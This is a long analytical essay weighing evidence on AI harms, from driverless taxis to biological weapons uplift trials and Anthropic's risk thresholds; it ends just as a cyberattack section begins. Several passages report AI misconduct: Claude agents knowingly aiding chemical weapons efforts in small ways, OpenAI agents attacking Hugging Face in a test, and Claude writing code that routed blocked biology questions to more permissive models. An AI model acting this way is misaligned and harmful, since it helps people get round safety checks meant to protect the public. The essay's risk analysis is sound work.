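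Driverless taxis have the best data, because companies record miles driven as well as crashes. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, staff of Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the estimate for human drivers requires adjustments for unreported crashes. But these problems probably do not explain such a large gap.

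The study covers too few miles to show whether the driverless cars prevent deaths. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about 0.7 deaths over the same distance. A list of incidents would make the cars seem more dangerous than human drivers, because it makes national news when a driverless car hits someone but usually not when a human driver does.

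Medicine has a few high-quality measurements of AI's effects. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which AI helped read the X-rays. Cancer appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial is good evidence that screening with AI was no worse, and AI greatly reduced the radiologists' work.

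These systems are specialised, so we cannot judge chatbots by their record. An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students, published in 2025, measured both the benefit and the harm of a chatbot. Compared with other students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice work correctly but then scored 17% lower in an exam without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Marcetic cites a survey in which 95% of college students used AI for assignments, but that figure doesn't measure how much they failed to learn, and the Turkish result suggests that the harm depends heavily on the product's design.

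### Which harms pass the threshold

| Harm | Hundreds of deaths or $1 billion? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong benefit decisions | Yes | How much was the software's fault |
| Fraud | Probably, every year | How much would have happened without AI |
| Suicide and medical advice | Cannot be judged | Whether chatbots raise or lower the death rate |
| Targeting in war | Cannot be judged | How many deaths AI added or prevented |
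| Persuasion | Cannot be judged | Whether it changes real votes |
| Sexual images | The measure does not fit | How to weigh the injury |

Any threshold based only on deaths and dollars is an unreliable measure of the harm in the last row. An image of a child's abuse, or a faked nude that a woman's colleagues have seen, can do lasting damage without costing anyone money, so millions of these images would still not reach a billion dollars in recorded losses.

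Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) repeats Marcetic's complaint that people neglect present harms. It lists cognitive decline and discrimination among those harms but gives no figures. The complaint is fair about fraud, since the losses are large and the FBI has only just begun to count them. For chatbots and suicide, the more urgent need is better data.

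Researchers could reasonably start with Doll and Hill's method, comparing people who died by suicide with similar people who did not, to see whether heavy chatbot use was more common among those who died. They would also have to allow for the possibility that despair drives people to chatbots, rather than the reverse. The study would need cooperation from OpenAI, which holds the conversations, and from governments, which hold the death records.

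## Does slow adoption keep the danger small?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the most careful argument for expecting AI's dangers to stay manageable. It argues that a technology that spreads slowly gives people time to notice the damage it does and respond. The argument has held up well as a forecast about jobs, but it is much less convincing about people who want to do harm or about the companies that build AI.

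### Four stages at four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, habits and laws change to suit it. In a World Bank talk based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan described how to measure each stage and what obstacles it faces, roughly as follows.

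| Stage | Example | What measures it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Standard tests, called benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of people working with and without the tool | A model can do the task, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn what it is good for |
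| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Company structures, laws and social norms |

People who expect AI adoption to be slow cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and they also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

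On this view, test scores are misleading because they measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions. A model's ability to sort legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a right answer. The ability to plan a case is the one that would transform the profession, but it is hard to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

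Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the hospital software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on the doctor's own diagnosis. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration slow adoption further.

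This evidence is good, but it doesn't cover simple automation or military AI. Robodebt did its damage with simple division, so a government can cause a disaster through automation without using advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret, which excludes the false report about the Chinese ship and the targeting systems in Gaza and Iran. These are among the gravest known cases.

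### Why people would stay in control

The second half of the argument is about control. In the newsletter version of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that firms will keep people in charge of AI mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They say regulation should fill the gaps. They do not expect a person to approve every action, since people who do that all day start to approve everything. They prefer methods engineers already use, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, and making it stop safely when something goes wrong.

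Driverless cars are the best example for people who argue that slow adoption keeps the danger small. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record, while its rival Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. Caution can therefore benefit a company, at least when crashes are visible and the company that caused them is easy to identify.

Many of their other examples are less comforting. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until governments made them pay for it. More than 3,200 people died in American coal mines in 1907 alone. Regulators likewise set new limits on automated trading after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. AI could follow the pattern of earlier technologies and still cause large-scale harm for decades before regulators caught up.

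AI would also be harder to control if it could persuade people to give up that control. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in April 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI was better than professional canvassers at raising donations. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because people often choose to give to charity, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out about an earlier test. But it does bring AI closer to what they predicted it would not do.

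### Capability has outrun adoption

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring.

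METR's January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent values by up to 20%, but at a four-month doubling time that sets the trend back by less than six weeks. More seriously, METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long, so this measure can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring.

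A model with a 12-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length, which few employers would accept from a person. METR can score its tasks automatically, whereas much office work depends on colleagues, unwritten rules and customers who change their minds.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The top score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, and then to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch calculates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024, at around 15 points a year. The pace has been fairly steady since then. The index has no natural unit, so a 10-point gain doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in usefulness. The index also shares the weaknesses of the tests it combines.

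Adoption has grown far more slowly than AI capabilities on most measures. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, long enough for METR's horizon to quadruple if it doubles every four months. Even where many people use AI, they may not use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

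*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply after GPT-5 began switching to this mode automatically for some questions. The episode supports the claim that access is not the same as use. It also shows that a company can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption for hundreds of millions of people with one product change.

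Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to keep improving but predict that the effects will be slow, so the capability figures are all compatible with their forecast. But the forecast depends on users being slow to change, which isn't true of all users.

### Attackers do not have to wait

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the economic half of the argument. He notes that unemployment is still below 5% and that employment and wages have risen for radiologists, who once seemed likely to lose their jobs to AI. He is much less reassured about danger, because AI might develop abilities that even its makers do not foresee.

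In their reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They say their forecast about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while their view of misuse rests on resilience and on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

A low adoption rate is almost useless for estimating how many dangerous people have access to AI. Suppose 100 people want to use AI to kill on a large scale, and a tenth of the population uses AI. If the 100 were typical, ten of them would be using it. But they would seek out any tool that suited their purpose, so all 100 could have it within days, while nine-tenths of the population still didn't use it.

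Slow adoption can increase the danger, because the likely victims are often organisations, which take up new tools more slowly than criminals do. A criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out. A hospital that wants to use the same model to find weaknesses in its own computers needs a budget, permission and staff, and it may be unable to switch off old equipment to repair it. The organisational delays that protect a receptionist's job therefore also leave the hospital exposed to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

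Narayanan and Kapoor draw their case for optimism from the history of computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, yet they have become mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

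Fuzzing is a reasonable precedent for using AI to find software flaws, but less so for using it to carry out whole attacks. A fuzzer typically leaves a skilled person to work out how to exploit what it finds, whereas an AI agent can also attempt the later steps. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on different obstacles, namely materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that people cannot easily learn from text. These could be strong protections, but each needs its own evidence, which the slow electrification of factories does not provide.

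### Laboratories adopt their own models first

AI laboratories also adopt new models with almost no delay. Their engineers can use a new model before any customer has it, and the product they are trying to improve is itself software. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, by Rai, reports figures from the company's amended share-offering documents. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In April, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, for the first time.

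Code is a poor measure of research progress, as Demirer and colleagues showed by comparing commits with releases. Customer prices also overstate what Claude's work costs Anthropic if the company charges a margin. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next, but a company about to sell shares has reason to describe an advantage that compounds. Anthropic also warned investors that this process could create a considerable safety risk if it speeds up progress.

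In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring research. It estimates that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities and often have to step in on longer jobs. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

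Partial automation may have only a modest effect on the speed of research. If AI did a share p of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast when p is 26%, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. Anthropic's 26% is not a share of working time, so the first figure is only an illustration, but automating the last few tasks that need a person would speed up research more than automating the many before them.

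### Could the process run away?

Thompson also describes the fear, common among people who expect superintelligence, that AI will enter a cycle of recursive self-improvement. Each model would build a better one, and abilities might rise faster than any institution could respond, which is often called an intelligence explosion. Thompson cites an estimate by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a 60% chance of reaching the threshold for recursive self-improvement by 2028.

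Such a process accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose the first generation built by AI takes 12 months, and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If the research stays equally hard, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on, which never exceeds 24 months. There would then be no limit to the number of generations built within two years. If the research instead becomes twice as hard with each generation, every generation takes 12 months and progress does not accelerate.

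In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on this danger. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026), they tentatively extrapolate that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The warning is significant because scientists at rival companies and prominent critics of the industry signed it, but the date depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, in November 2027 if it doubled every four months, or in early 2029 if it doubled every seven. In both cases the model would still fail at tasks of that length half the time.

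So far, the outside evidence doesn't show an intelligence explosion. Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to its earlier pace, even though the laboratories were automating much more of their own work. This is fairly good evidence that progress had not doubled in speed by then, but weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026, since a model released in September reflects research from the preceding months. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

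Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor headlined their account of two such case studies "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are very few, and "yet" leaves open that agents may later succeed. Still, the result fits the formula above, because people are left with the slowest part, which is producing research that experts accept.

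According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a deeper reason for calm is that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the model, in the need for experiments, data, customers and permission. They think no model can remove these limits by improving its own design. This argument is persuasive for drug trials and court cases, but weaker for breaking into computers, which requires no clinical trial or customer. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

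They also maintain that AI's risks appear when somebody deploys it, not while a company is developing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. This shows that a model with internet access can do damage outside a laboratory before its slow diffusion has begun, though one case does not overturn the general rule.

### Resilience or restriction?

If attackers and laboratories can use new abilities at once, society has two main ways to protect itself. It can keep the most dangerous models away from most people, or it can prepare for the day when everybody has them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the second. They do not reject the first entirely, but they want a higher standard of justification for a policy the more it has these features:

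- it restricts an activity because of expected harm, before anyone has shown that the harm happens;
- it burdens companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it;
- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical objection to stopping the spread of powerful models is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Nuclear weapons depend on a material that is very hard to make, and controlling it has still taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. But the basic techniques for building AI are public. A government that wanted to keep powerful models from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, and probably ordinary paid access too. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this would lead to a permanent system of licences for software and research.

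They point to past overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The comparison is a fair warning that restrictions can do harm, but some restrictions on AI could still be justified, because encryption turned out to be far more useful for defence than for attack and some AI abilities might not.

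How long restriction can delay the danger depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a few months at most. In October 2025 Epoch estimated an average of about three months on its index, but a year earlier it had estimated about a year. Benchmarks may understate the gap, because a model can match a rival's test scores and still be worse at long, unfamiliar tasks. In late September 2026 the leading open-weight model, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index by Xiaomi's own account, against 58 for Anthropic's best model. Its closest open-weight competitors were also Chinese, so an American licensing law could not stop the developers of these models from publishing them.

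Even a short delay can help if defenders use it. Suppose restrictions keep a new ability from attackers for three months, while defenders get early access to the same model and start repairs at once. If the repairs take three months, the delay removes the period of danger entirely. If they take a year, it shortens that period by a quarter, and if a poorly funded hospital needs five years, by only 5%. Restriction therefore does the least for organisations with weak resilience, which are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

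The case for restricting AI is stronger when the damage is irreversible, as with deaths in an epidemic, than when it can be repaired, as when a company restores stolen or corrupted files from a backup. Restrictions also stop casual offenders who would not go to the trouble of running a large open-weight model on their own hardware. But Narayanan argued in his World Bank talk that limiting the spread of AI makes shocks more sudden, because people have had no practice with smaller ones. In the reply to Thompson, he and Kapoor add that one discovery that made training much cheaper could break the whole system of control.

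To improve resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor propose rewarding people who report software flaws, helping hospitals and schools test their own defences with AI, and improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures would help even if an attacker did not use a chatbot. But they require legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government is bad at this. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides of the debate support.

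## Could AI help a few people kill many?

When developers and governments warn that people could misuse AI to cause mass death, they most often name biological and chemical weapons. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so killing more people requires making and releasing more of it. A contagious disease can keep spreading after its release, so in principle a very small group could kill a very large number of people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for materials, equipment and practical skill to stop most such groups. A laboratory trial has now tested how much AI helps with practical skill.

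### An attack is a chain

To carry out an attack, a group needs the intent to kill, knowledge of what to do, materials, laboratory skill, the ability to produce enough of the weapon, and a way to release it. Failure at any of these stages ends the attempt, so the chance of success is the chances at each stage multiplied together. The figures below are invented and assume that the group already has the intent.

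| Case | Knowledge | Materials | Laboratory skill | Production | Release | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80% | 50% | 2% | 25% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI supplies all the knowledge | 100% | 50% | 2% | 25% | 50% | 1 in 800 |
| AI makes up for missing skill | 80% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 50% | 1 in 50 |
| AI does both, but suppliers refuse most orders | 100% | 0.5% | 40% | 25% | 50% | 1 in 4,000 |

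Perfect knowledge barely helps this group, because it would probably have found what it needed anyway. Help with laboratory skill makes success 20 times as likely, because lack of skill usually stopped the group. In the last row, AI provides both kinds of help, but the group is still less likely to succeed than it would be without AI, because it can no longer get the materials. Evidence that a chatbot knows some dangerous biology is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage stops most people.

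Real attacks are more complicated, because a group that fails can try again and AI might help a little at every stage. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of the five stages in the table, the whole attack would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a trial of large language models (LLMs) by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

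The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory. Together, their five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques. They were told only the goal of each task and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

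Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

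The researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and a modest hindrance, but they put the probability that AI helps at about 86%. The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, no higher than for a single task, so there was no sign that small gains multiplied from one task to the next.

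Other results also suggest modest help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. In a task that required design as well as hands-on work, the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice may not know enough to notice.

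The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately, and the models had no filters to block dangerous questions. It was harder in other ways, because the participants had only eight weeks and could not ask another person for help or study at home.

The age of the models matters more. Most dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. No later laboratory trial of novices appears to have used 2026 models, and no published controlled trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists with lab work.

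### Better on paper than at the bench

Most other tests ask people to answer questions or write a plan. *Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, although OpenAI had run a similar one on GPT-4 in early 2024.

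Two early written tests found no statistically significant benefit from AI: OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and a RAND study published the same month.

Newer models do much better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it across eight sets of biology questions. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, PhD-level biologists who used the model earned 64% of the available marks for a written plan, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The graders judged that even the best plans were not fully workable.

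A fourfold gain on written tests is compatible with a 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory because written tests mostly measure knowledge, while the laboratory trial also measured manual skill and the ability to recognise a mistake. A novice with an excellent plan may still fail in the laboratory. But a trained biologist already has much of the practical skill, so a better plan could be what they still need. The laboratory trial is therefore more reassuring about amateurs than about experts.

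### How Anthropic judges its own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

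Even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model from October 2026, counts as CB-1, so the lower threshold no longer separates the most advanced models from the cheap ones. Anthropic assessed Haiku's abilities in this area with automated tests alone, without human experts or participants.

A company can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without having found that it is. Anthropic first turned on its stricter protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because rising test scores meant it could no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI took a similar precaution with one of its agents two months later. Neither decision shows that a novice with a chatbot could complete a weapon, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that the models of that time would have been enough.

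Opus 5.5 seems to be closer to the upper threshold than its predecessors. Anthropic limits the model's help with some biology research that could also be used for harm, but did not do so for the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5.5. In June 2026, Anthropic had already found the CB-2 decision much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

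These judgements are largely Anthropic's own. It wrote the thresholds, chose the tests and interpreted the results. For Claude Mythos 5.1, three experts gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons, but Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its biological and chemical conclusions. It did let outsiders examine a version of the model for other risks.

The wording of the upper threshold has also changed. It used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Now a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test seems harder to meet, because a model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing the best specialists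 in the world.

Two further problems make the danger hard to judge from tests of one model. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still help with them when it works as an agent. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer in tests, they sometimes knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Agents can also use specialised biology software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped to fund the laboratory trial, warns that an agent and its software together may have abilities that testers miss when they examine each separately.

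### The accounts that Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence about its own customers before.

The case with the widest reach began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would alter a mosquito-borne virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for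 this change.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to two of its weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that those two had mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

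The last two cases involved toxins, in projects that mostly had medical goals. The filter let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A researcher in one of these cases told Claude to keep the toxins' identity vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. The people were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Their concealment is weaker evidence than it seems, because scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve have to hide to use Claude for any purpose. Vague progress reports are more suspicious, but state research programmes also keep secrets for other reasons. Anthropic separately checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts,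 most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic argues that a sophisticated attacker would make the work look harmless, and cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, in which thousands of scientists did not know they were working on weapons. The precedent is real, but the argument also implies that nobody could tell a clever attacker from an honest scientist by their conversations alone, since both would appear to be doing harmless research.

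Outsiders cannot check the cases either. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect the people involved, and The National (2026) quotes a social media user who objected that such claims "cannot be verified". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* also blurs the evidence. It describes the cases as showing what the models can do, but Anthropic said that about laboratory-style evaluations.

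The cases are better evidence about governments than about a few people acting alone. The scientists had institutions and funding, and some had access to secure laboratories, so AI would mainly save them time. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official responsible for biological and chemical defence, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026) that only trusted researchers should have access to AI this capable in biology. Anthropic's filters nearly do this for some of its models. But the policy depends heavily on every other developer doing the same, as the platform's switch to more permissive models shows.

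### Why so few attacks have succeeded

Sceptics have heard similar warnings before, and no epidemic made in a garage followed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, published in 2014, examines earlier claims that new tools would soon let amateurs make dangerous organisms at home. A 2003 article described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off", and a 2008 article described a possible world in which practically anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage.

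Groups with far more resources than a garage lab have also failed to kill many people with biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it intended to kill huge numbers of people. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anybody. It turned to chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in Oregon. About 750 people fell ill, and nobody died.

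Most of the Swiss life scientists in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* thought the risk of biological misuse was very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They pointed out that the necessary tools had existed for years, yet research had been misused on a large scale only once, in the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

This record is good evidence that biological attacks are difficult and that few people try them, but weaker evidence about what would happen if they became easier. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, who already had the skills that Aum's members lacked. If people with both the will and the means are dangerous but very rare, the risk from AI depends on whether it makes them more common.

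Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to cause mass death by disease, and one person in 100,000 is able to. If will and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI made one person in 1,000 able to do it, the expected number would rise to one, even if no more people wanted to do it than before.

These numbers are invented too, and the assumption that will and ability are unrelated is doubtful. Years of scientific training may deter people with violent plans, and they put students among colleagues who might notice something wrong. But if this helps protect society, a tool that replaced the training would weaken that protection too.

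The laboratory trial partly supports each side. About 94% of novices failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI, as the sceptics would expect. However, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Lack of practical skill is a real obstacle, but it is smaller for some tasks than others, and we cannot tell which ones from written arguments about "tacit knowledge".

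### Defences outside the AI companies

Filters on Claude cannot stop someone who uses a different model. Anthropic warns that when another developer trains a model on Claude's answers without permission, the new model can gain some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Defences at the later stages of the chain work no matter where the attacker got the knowledge.

Screening DNA orders is the most developed example. Laboratories commonly buy custom DNA from specialised suppliers. Since 2009, leading suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have compared orders with databases of dangerous sequences and checked who their customers are. If an order matches, the supplier examines it more closely and can refuse it. A refusal resembles the last row of the table, in which a block on materials cancels out AI's help with knowledge and skill.

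But suppliers in most countries can choose whether to screen, and an attacker needs only one that does not. In 2024 the American government told federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

AI can also make screening harder. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team worked with suppliers to update the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

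International controls are stronger for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit chemical plants, and governments restrict trade in important ingredients. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

Other measures reduce the number of deaths after an attack. Health agencies can test sewage for unfamiliar diseases, stockpile protective masks and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Anthropic (2026) has asked governments to invest in this kind of resilience to make a biological attack harder to carry out. The same preparations would save lives in an outbreak that began with an animal or a laboratory accident.

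## Could AI-assisted cyberattacks cause losses on the scale of a disaster?

Computer failures have cost billions of dollars several times without AI, whereas no small group has yet started a deadly epidemic. To cause large-scale harm through hacking, AI would only have to make such computer failures more common or enable more people to cause them.

### Why some computer failures cost billions

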